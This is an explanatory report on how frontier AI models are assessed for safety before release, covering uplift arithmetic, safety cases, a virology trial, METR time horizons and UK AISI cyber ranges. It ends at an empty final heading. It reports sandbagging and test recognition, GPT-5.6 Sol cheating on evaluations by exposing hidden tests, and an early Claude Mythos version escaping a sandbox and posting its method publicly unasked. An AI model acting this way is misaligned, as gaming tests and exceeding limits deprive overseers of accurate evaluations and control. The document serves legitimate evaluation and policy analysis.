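# Assessing the safety of advanced general-purpose AI before release, and using the results in national strategy

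## Safety assessment before release and the decisions it can inform

Pre-deployment assessment is the evaluation of an AI model's risks before people outside the developing company can use it. Assessors consider what the model can do in tests, what measures would limit its misuse, and who will use it and for what. Developers assess their own models, and government institutes and independent evaluators also test some of them. The findings most directly inform a company's decision to release a model, hold it back or restrict its use. Governments also use them, along with much other information, to decide how their country should develop AI, defend against it or sell it abroad.

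Public debate often focuses on artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific synthesis that began with a mandate from world leaders, uses a stricter definition that covers all or almost all cognitive tasks, and treats such a system as hypothetical. Assessors mostly work with frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) limits the category to systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad suite of benchmarks, so a model can leave the category when newer ones overtake it, even if it is still just as dangerous.

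Deployment means putting a model to use, and it comes in degrees. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) counts both release to certain users and application to certain real tasks as deployment. The developer's own staff may work with a model before any release (internal deployment). The developer may then give access to a few trusted customers, open the model to the public through an application programming interface (API), or publish its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), after which nobody can recall them.

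### Why assessors do not wait for AGI

A model can be dangerous without being general. Bengio and colleagues describe current ability as "jagged", with leading systems reaching gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still struggling to count the objects in a picture. Such a system fails any strict test of general intelligence but may still write working malware. Developers do not need an agreed definition of AGI to act on such risks. In 2025 several added safeguards to new models because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

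Legislators have mostly taken the same approach. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers frontier models as defined in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and "general-purpose models with systemic risk" under the European Union's AI Act. Neither category requires a finding of AGI, and neither does the US category "covered frontier model", a model that US agencies place above a classified cyber-capability threshold under Executive Order 14409.

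Policymakers also face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Capabilities change within months while evidence of harm builds up slowly, so early rules may prove useless or harmful, and late ones may leave people exposed. Assessment before release produces some evidence early, though it is imperfect for reasons that come up at nearly every step below.

### The harms that assessors look for

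Five risk areas recur in these assessments, and the first two involve people who use a model to do harm. In a cyberattack, a model can find flaws in software, write malicious code or run an intrusion. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues cite, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. With biological and chemical weapons, the worry is that a model could give expert-level instruction to people who lack the expertise, though it is hard to judge how much the difficulty of getting materials still holds them back.

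Loss of control means AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Automated AI research means models do the work of building better models. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) treats automated AI research separately because it has no single path to harm but could worsen the other risks, and proposes monitoring whether AI progress departs from its earlier trend. Evaluators often measure how well a model handles long tasks by its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

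Harm to society is the least clearly defined area. It includes job losses, manipulation and weakened human judgement, which build up across many users and products. The methods described below are poorly suited to assessing it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) offers one of the more complete procedures, but does not claim that the procedure works for diffuse risks such as labour market disruption.

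### From a threat scenario to a decision

An assessment starts with a threat scenario that specifies who attacks whom and by what means. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which moderately skilled criminal groups attack small and medium-sized firms with ransomware, using AI to harvest email addresses, generate the malware and write convincing phishing messages. To determine what the model adds, the assessor then needs a baseline estimate of what those groups achieve with little or no AI.

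The next step is the dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether the model can do something that would enable severe harm. For cyberattack, this may be an exercise on a practice network. Anterola and colleagues rely on one in which AI agents attempt a 32-step attack on a corporate network. The result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort to draw out the model's best performance. Ziosi and colleagues note that testers may fall short by allowing less computing time, fewer attempts or poorer tools than later users will have, and that small changes in the wording of a prompt can shift the score.

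Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and that in experiments some have performed worse when evaluated than they did otherwise, which researchers call sandbagging. Passing a test is therefore fairly strong evidence that a model has the skill being tested, but failing is weaker evidence that it lacks the skill.

The assessor then examines the safeguards, which include refusals, classifiers that screen requests and answers, monitoring and restricted access. As part of this, a "red team" tries to defeat them as an attacker would. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. A red team that finds no weaknesses may have had too little time or access.

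Residual risk is the risk that remains after the assessor accounts for the safeguards. The developer compares this risk with an acceptance criterion, ideally one it set beforehand, and decides whether to release the model, release it in stages, add safeguards and assess again, or stop.

### Expected harm and uplift

Put as arithmetic, the quantity behind all this is an expected value. Anterola and colleagues, following Murray and colleagues, write the expected yearly harm as a sum over scenarios *j*:

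*H* = Σⱼ (*N*ⱼ × *P*ⱼ × *h*ⱼ)

Here *N* is the frequency of attempts, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* the damage from a success. Uplift is the change that the model makes to this sum:

Uplift = *H* with the model − *H* without it

In a trial with human participants, the word refers more narrowly to how much better people do a harmful task with the model than with the tools they already have. That result can inform *P*, and perhaps *N*, but it is not by itself an estimate of harm.

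As a hypothetical example, suppose criminals make 1,000 ransomware attempts a year in one scenario, 2% succeed, and each success costs $500,000. Expected harm is $10 million. If a model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, expected harm rises to $22.5 million. Either change alone would have added $5 million, but together they add an uplift of $12.5 million because the terms multiply. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) calls the increase in attempts volume uplift and the increase in success rate efficacy uplift. It also includes target uplift, where attackers become able to go after larger and better-defended victims.

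When an attack has several stages that must all succeed, Anterola and colleagues calculate its chance of success by multiplying the probabilities of the stages, each conditional on the success of those before it. If three stages have chances of 90%, 90% and 10%, the whole attack succeeds about 8% of the time. A model that makes the first two stages certain raises that only to 10%, while a model that raises the third stage to 50% raises it to about 40%. An impressive score on a skill that attackers already have may therefore matter much less than a modest gain at the stage most likely to fail.

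Anterola and colleagues' estimate of a model's expected harm includes a multiplier for how the model is released. The multiplier is 1 for public API access, below 1 for gated access, and can exceed 1 for open weights, since anyone can copy a published model, retrain it and remove its safety layers.

The numbers are hard to fill in. Anterola and colleagues base their cyber estimate on global damage of about $500 billion a year, from a source whose 90% interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. Anterola and colleagues describe their own parameter values as illustrative priors, and they conclude that the evidence on biological risk is too thin to support any figure. Murray and colleagues ask experts for a central estimate and a range for each term, then run simulations that carry the uncertainty through to the total.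 This method accounts for uncertainty within a scenario but not for scenarios that nobody wrote down, and *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that for frontier AI even the relevant events cannot all be listed.

A numerical score can also make an assessment look more methodical than it is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a developer that scores each hazard from 1 to 64 by likelihood, severity and observability without clearly explaining how it sets the component scores. The formula seems most useful for checking what an assessment has left out. For example, a report on a capability test that doesn't cover the number of attackers or the damage includes an estimate of at most one of the formula's terms.

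### Acceptance criteria and safety cases

In practice, companies rarely compare an estimate of expected harm with a limit. Instead, they set capability thresholds in advance and specify the precautions required when a model reaches each one. OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels for cyber capability are examples. Testing whether a model has reached a threshold is easier than measuring its risk. But as Ziosi and colleagues point out, a capability assessment concerns what a model can do, and someone still has to show that a model below the threshold is safe enough.

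Other industries have firmer criteria. The US Federal Aviation Administration itself sets the limit on failures that would prevent safe flight and landing, requiring that they occur less than once in a billion flight hours. For AI, California's and New York's laws define catastrophic risk as a material contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. These definitions specify the size of the harm but not how improbable it must be. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also calls for a safety margin to allow for weak elicitation, later gains in capability and safeguards that users get around. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave out such margins. They also find no settled answer on how to combine different kinds of risk, or on whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

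Buhl and colleagues offer an illustrative numerical criterion under which a model is unacceptable if it has a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Nobody can measure a rate that low by testing the model, so the developer has to argue from indirect evidence that the risk is below the threshold, in a document called a safety case.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl and colleagues divide it into objectives (what "safe enough" means), arguments, evidence, and a scope outside which the case no longer holds. The developer writes the case, an internal or outside reviewer examines it, and the decision-makers receive both the case and the review. The system is presumed unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. Their example for a current model is an "inability argument"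 that the model could not cause catastrophe even if it tried, because its capabilities stay below a series of limits. The argument includes a buffer for a year of expected improvement from better tools and prompting, and no longer holds once the model's improvement exceeds that buffer. If a model does have a dangerous capability, this argument no longer works, and the developer has to show that the safeguards hold or that the model will not use the capability to cause catastrophe.

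Safety cases come from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) stresses that engineers there maintain them through the life of a system. Whether they suit AI is an open question. Critics in safety engineering have long warned that safety cases can create false assurance, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work. Ziosi and colleagues add that they are less valuable where risks are numerous, ill-defined or hard to model, and frontier AI largely fits that description. Still, unlike a table of test scores, a safety case sets out its reasoning in writing, so a reviewer can challenge it.

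It is less clear who accepts the risk than how to describe it. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism that validates a developer's decision before release. Risks may also arise before release. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) observe in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment, although much of the risk depends on how developers use and govern the models internally. OpenAI reports an example in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). During limited internal use of a model for long-running tasks, the company saw failures that its existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed. It paused access, built new evaluations and monitoring, and then restored limited use.

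### What a country has to decide

The release decision concerns one model, under stated conditions of access and with known safeguards. A government that asks how its country should steer AI development faces a question about many models, most of which do not exist yet. It has five main levers:

- access: who, at home and abroad, may use a model
- cyber defence: how quickly defenders find and repair weaknesses, including with the help of the same models
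- research funding, for AI itself, for safety and for evaluation
- chips and exports: the supply of computing hardware, and sales of hardware or models to other countries
- pace: how fast developers train and deploy more capable systems

Testing a single model can usefully inform some of these decisions. If a model can find serious flaws in common software, that is a reason to restrict access for a while and let defenders use it first. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) accordingly counts approval or filing rules and arrangements for suspending or withdrawing models among the signs that a country can control deployment.

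Policies on chip supply and research funding take years to have an effect, however, so governments need forecasts to set them. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress will plateau, continue steadily or accelerate sharply by 2030. A test taken today cannot show which of these will happen, though a series of comparable tests over time would help. Running such a series requires evaluators with enough staff and money. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) urges funders to treat continuous evaluation as critical infrastructure because existing organisations lack the resources to keep pace with AI development.

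The same test result can lead to different decisions depending on what rivals are doing. If a foreign model with the same dangerous skill is already free to download, releasing another adds little harm. Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI takes other actors' behaviour into account through the concept of "marginal risk", the risk that a model adds to what already exists. But the total risk rises if every developer justifies its release this way, so a government has to consider the total as well. It also has to guess whether restraint at home would lead others to hold back or just give them the lead. Bengio and colleagues write that countries may face a trade-off between domestic capability and safety measures when they doubt that others will take comparable steps.

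The expected-harm formula leaves out a model's benefits, which also matter to the decision. A model that helps attackers find flaws also helps defenders repair them, and it is uncertain which side gains more. Medical and scientific uses count too, as does dependence on a supplier. The sudden withdrawal of an American model could hurt a country that relies on it, even if the model had passed every safety test. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), which argues on behalf of such countries, recommends including loss of access in national risk registers and regularly testing a switch to open-weight models run on domestic computers.

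### From Bletchley to the agreements of 2024

The present arrangements date from 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, an independent evaluation organisation, introduced the idea of a company policy that ties precautions to dangerous capabilities, and a developer piloted the first one that September. In November governments met at Bletchley Park and declared that particular safety risks arise at the frontier of AI. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), to test frontier models, and the United States announced a counterpart in its Commerce Department, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies agreed to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Sixteen companies had promised to publish safety frameworks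 before the Paris summit of February 2025. By October 2024, according to Buhl and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the smaller developer Magic had done so. All these commitments were voluntary, as were the agreements OpenAI and Anthropic made in August 2024 to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release.

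## A biology trial and a time-horizon estimate, and what each can support

Agreements like these give evaluators access to a model, but how far a decision can rely on their results depends on the measurements. This section examines two from 2026, a laboratory trial of whether language models help beginners with work in virology and METR's estimate of how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can complete. Both teams published their uncertainties, which are large enough to matter for policy.

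### A trial with 153 beginners

Language models outperform experts on several written tests of biology, but such tests cannot show whether a beginner with a model would get further in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized controlled trial of this question. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI alongside the ordinary internet, and 76 to use the internet with access to language models blocked. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with safety training but no technical instruction.

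The tasks modelled reverse genetics, which means building a virus from its known genetic sequence, and used a virus that laboratories often use to carry genes into cells. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Hong and colleagues registered this outcome in advance, so they could not pick a more flattering one later. The staff judging the samples did not know which group each came from. Four people with a model completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five with only the internet (6.6%).

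The models made no visible difference, then, but this is a weaker finding than it sounds. The difference between the groups is −1.4 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) ≈ 0.038

or 3.8 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% confidence interval from −8.8 to +6.1 points. That formula is rough when so few people succeed, and Newcombe's method, which copes better with small counts, widens the interval to between −9.9 and +6.9. The trial therefore cannot exclude a gain of 6 or 7 points, which would roughly double the completion rate, from 6.6% to about 13%. Hong and colleagues' own interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

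The trial rules out gains as large as those expected beforehand. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming completion rates of 18.8% without a model and 40.4% with one, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. Those figures imply gains of about 22 and 15 percentage points, both well outside the interval. They also imply that a model slightly more than doubles a beginner's chances, which the trial cannot rule out. The ratio is probably more useful for estimating expected harm, since nobody has reason to think that real attackers start from this laboratory's 6.6% baseline.

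Almost everyone failed. Hong and colleagues calculate that if language models had doubled the odds of completion, a trial with so few successes would have detected it only about 36% of the time. They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks, including two outside the core sequence, in a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. It estimates that success on a "typical" task was 1.42 times as likely with a language model, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper end matches that of the earlier interval by coincidence.) They ran this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less trust than the registered outcome, but other results also favored the group with language models. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of that group reached the step. In cell culture, 68.8% of them succeeded,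 compared with 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner.

For DNA assembly, however, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents, errors that beginners would have struggled to notice. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

The result also has limits. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured what they could contribute, not the residual risk of the products on sale. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as a real attacker would. They were also inexperienced at using the models, and 40% of those with access to one never showed it an image. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case. GPT-5 became available to participants with about two weeks left, and as of October 2026 there seemed to be no public laboratory trial of this kind with 2026 models.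 The trial is good evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models could turn beginners into competent virologists in two months, but it is poor evidence that those models added nothing and almost no evidence about their successors.

### Fitting a time horizon

Software tests are less short of data, because a model can attempt the same task many times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful completion times as each task's length. The model then makes six attempts at each of more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. To these results METR fits a logistic curve, which one can write as

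*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. Suppose that β is 1 and the horizon is 16 hours. The model would then succeed 80% of the time on four-hour tasks, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes. The last figure would be an extrapolation. METR does not report 99% horizons because they would require many more tasks, all very short and almost free of errors.

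A 16-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work unattended for 16 hours or do whatever a professional does in two days. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelance contractor who lacks the context of the job. In *Against the METR graph*, the critic Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic because a program scores them and they involve no other agents. Witkin also objects that METR drew its human comparison group from a very small and biased sample of its peers. METR concedes much of the first objection, acknowledging that agents do worse on messier tasks and that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

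Marcus raises a different objection in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that a 50% bar shows nothing about reliability. This is a serious problem when judging whether a model can replace an engineer. It matters less for a cyberattack, where a failed attempt may do the attacker little harm and a single success may be enough. Retrying helps less than the percentage suggests, though. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed on another third, so repeated attempts would have made a difference only on the rest.

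### Why the long end is uncertain

To fit the curve, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and for the best models these must be very long. Such tasks are expensive because a professional needs two working days for one attempt at a 16-hour task, and some attempts fail. Each task must also be self-contained, automatically gradable and impossible to split into independent pieces. METR points out that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once.

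The suite has few tasks of this length, so the estimates for recent models are imprecise. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR (2026) already described its enlarged suite as nearly saturated in its February progress report. When it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

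The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, partly because the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty. Over a year, the old figure implies roughly tenfold growth and the new one about seventeenfold. The error will compound if a government extrapolates either figure for several years.

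### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

With GPT-5.6 Sol a further problem arose. METR (2026) tested the model before its release and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same standard agent software. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. (This cheating stayed inside the test, unlike the escapes into real systems that came to light that summer.) The horizon then depends on how METR scores those attempts:

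| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

None of these treatments is clearly right. Counting the attempts as failures assumes that the model could not have solved the tasks honestly, which nobody knows, and counting them as successes gives credit for finding the answer key. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the informative long tasks, and the upper end of the interval rose to more than five years of full-time work. METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust.

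METR still judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in capabilities. The inference is reasonable, but it is not a direct measurement. The scores came from OpenAI, the company under assessment, and an argument from the trend is weakest when a model departs from it, which is the case that matters most. OpenAI also had the right to approve the published text. METR writes that this review did not change its conclusions, but that the public should not rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

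METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows that an imprecise estimate can be good enough. METR put the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk incremental improvement. The range was wide, but no plausible value would have changed that judgement. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the plausible values run from a working day to several years, and the judgement would surely change somewhere in that range.

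Evaluators have since looked for other measures. In September, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks, including a contest to speed up the training of a small language model and an exercise in conceptual argument. METR published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The models are weaker on tasks that need judgement. METR staff considered none of the evaluations that models designed to be useful, although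 they rated newer models "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from clearly below it a year earlier.

Records from actual work offer another check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' estimated success rate on internal research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. So in October they still failed more than half of these tasks, which are far shorter than even the lowest of METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from company data that AI reaches 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from benchmarks give task lengths 41 and 33 times higher, respectively. Some of the gap comes from how task length is defined, since an expert who knows a codebase works much faster than METR's contractors.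 Naam argues that the gap is too large for this to explain fully, and that it is growing.

### Weak elicitation and models that recognise a test

Those records suggest that benchmarks overstate what a model achieves in practice, but weak elicitation makes them understate it. A recent example is GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, the model scored 62.7% under the standard procedure, which strips out its reasoning after each move, and 99.9% when it could keep that reasoning. Comparing companies requires a common procedure, but estimating what an attacker could do with the model requires the procedure under which it performs better.

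METR tries to limit the problem by first tuning its agent software on a small set of practice tasks and later checking that the model had enough computing budget. This usually takes at least one to two weeks. Attackers have more time and may build tools that no tester thought of. The same limit applies to exercises on a practice network, such as UK AISI's cyber range. In a trial with people, elicitation also depends on the participants. Hong and colleagues found no sign that heavier users of the models did better in cell culture. More practice of the same kind therefore might not have helped, but skilled users remain untested.

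Test recognition is harder to correct for. Testers can partly deal with sandbagging by trying other prompts, tools and tasks and looking for inconsistent scores. Hidden intentions are more difficult to detect, because a well-behaved model and one that has learned to look well-behaved produce the same record. METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about its test environment. It was somewhat reassured that the model cheated openly, because it thought OpenAI would probably also have detected something worse. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, since they may have learned to evade detection. Neither good nor bad behaviour in a test is therefore fully reassuring. METR says that addressing this problem requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

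### When a test cannot rule a danger out

One view is that when a danger remains possible after testing, a developer should take precautions until it can show that the danger is absent. The developers that added biological safeguards in 2025 acted on this view, and the trial gives them no strong reason to remove those safeguards. The case for precaution is that needless restrictions on biology questions inconvenience researchers, while a lack of necessary ones could do far more harm by contributing to an epidemic. This case is strongest when the test is weak, because a trial that would usually miss a doubling of the odds provides little evidence of safety when it finds no effect.

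The opposing view is that "cannot rule out" is far too easy a standard to meet. No trial can narrow its interval to exactly zero effect, so under a rule of acting on every remaining possibility, no result could count against action. Restrictions also have drawbacks, for instance for people who work on vaccines. And benchmarks have overstated practical ability before, as Hong and colleagues found in the laboratory and Naam finds inside AI companies. Naam and Marcus both ask for real-world evidence before anyone treats a rising benchmark as an emergency, though neither argues that governments should wait for proof of harm.

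The conclusion of a safety assessment can depend on who has the burden of proof, as a recent dispute over Anthropic shows. The company has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors) that Anthropic said in August 2026 that its models had not reached that point. METR then spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and estimated that by October progress was about twice as fast as a year before, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. The threshold lies inside that range, so neither Anthropic nor its critics can use the estimate to prove whether the company has crossed it.

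The commentator Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, treats the estimate as an urgent warning, though he grants that it could be wrong or that progress could hit bottlenecks. He quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Naam points to an economic analysis in which higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration, whereas METR ruled out computing power as the cause. Outsiders cannot easily settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most convincing. This seems a good reason to place more of the burden on developers, who hold the evidence and can decide how much of it to share.

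Both sides could agree before a test on how large an effect would justify which measure. They could require stronger evidence for a long halt than for measures that are easier to reverse, such as a few weeks' delay or tighter access for unvetted users. The evaluator could then design a test that can detect an effect of the agreed size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, the biology trial would have needed about 320 people in each group by the usual formula, four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Even with the smaller groups, the trial took eight weeks, and OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model before it ended.

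## Claude Mythos Preview and the response of governments

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with unusual skill at attacking software, without waiting for a conclusive measurement. It announced the model on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations, for cyber defence. UK AISI published its own tests that month, and by mid-May British financial authorities were warning firms about models of this kind.

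### What Anthropic found and decided

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's published account of its tests, dates the first wide internal use to 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Early training results had pointed to a large jump in ability, so Anthropic spent 24 hours beforehand reviewing the model's behaviour, which it had not done with earlier models. The company admits that it still did not know how risky the early versions were when its staff began using them. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to break out of a secured computer and message a researcher. It did so, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked.

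The cyber results decided the matter. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic used from Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises, on every attempt, so the company could no longer learn much from that benchmark.

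Anthropic nevertheless concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It judged the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and found that the model did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, though it was less confident of this than for any earlier model. Anthropic notes in a footnote that the restriction did not follow from the Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks. The company instead made a judgement about cyber misuse, without a threshold fixed in advance. This let it act on evidence that its policy did not cover, but left outsiders without a written criterion for checking the restriction or any later decision to relax it.

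### Who got access

Anthropic named its access programme Project Glasswing. The 11 outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Participants could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Once these ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

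Classifiers monitored this use for signs of abuse, such as someone developing a computer worm. Anthropic chose not to let them block anything, because blocking would also have interrupted legitimate defenders, so the main safeguard was the choice of who could use the model.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements first. By then, according to the company's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and verifying and repairing them had become the bottleneck. In October Anthropic opened a wider programme with three tiers of access, for which security teams can apply.

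### A simulated attack in 32 steps

UK AISI had early access to the model and tested it in two ways. The simpler tests were "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a target system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each challenge tests only one skill, and a real intrusion requires many steps in sequence.

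The AI Security Institute built a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from the first survey of the network to full takeover. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, which would cost between $2,500 and $12,500 at Anthropic's participant prices, depending on the mix of input and output. Performance was still improving at that limit.

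Ten attempts say little about the exact success rate. If *p* is the true rate, the lower end of an exact 95% interval is the value at which three or more successes in ten would come up only 2.5% of the time:

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ − 10*p*(1 − *p*)⁹ − 45*p*²(1 − *p*)⁸ = 0.025

The lower end of the interval is about 7%. The upper end, at which three or fewer successes would be equally rare, is about 65%. In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model, had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, which gives an interval of about 26% to 88%.

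The two intervals overlap heavily. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a 37% probability of a gap at least this large if the versions were equally good. A real improvement is more likely given that the newer version also completed the institute's other range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that range before. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The earlier version had got stuck in the range's ordinary office-computing part.

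These intervals cover only chance variation between attempts on one network. They don't account for differences between networks, and real ones are often harder. On the range, the attacker already has a foothold inside the network, no defenders respond, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. At a 30% success rate, five independent attempts would succeed at least once 83% of the time, but on a monitored network the first failure might alert the staff. The AI Security Institute concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access to them, but the institute cannot say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. It plans ranges with active monitoring and real-time response.

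The institute's April test also used a weaker version of Mythos Preview. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI, explains that Glasswing partners received the stronger version from the start. The April result therefore understated the capabilities of the model that companies were already using, and no better estimate was available until May.

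### The trend in cyber tasks

UK AISI also measures AI models' time horizons for cyber tasks at an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold in a year. By February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, or growing nearly sixfold in a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. UK AISI does not yet know whether they mark a lasting acceleration or an isolated jump.

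The February estimate is fairly stable, since leaving out any one model gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The newest models are harder to measure because the suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, with few timed human attempts at them. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even under a tight limit of 2.5 million tokens, so the suite was too easy to find the limit of its abilities, much as METR's was.

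### From the test results to ministries and banks

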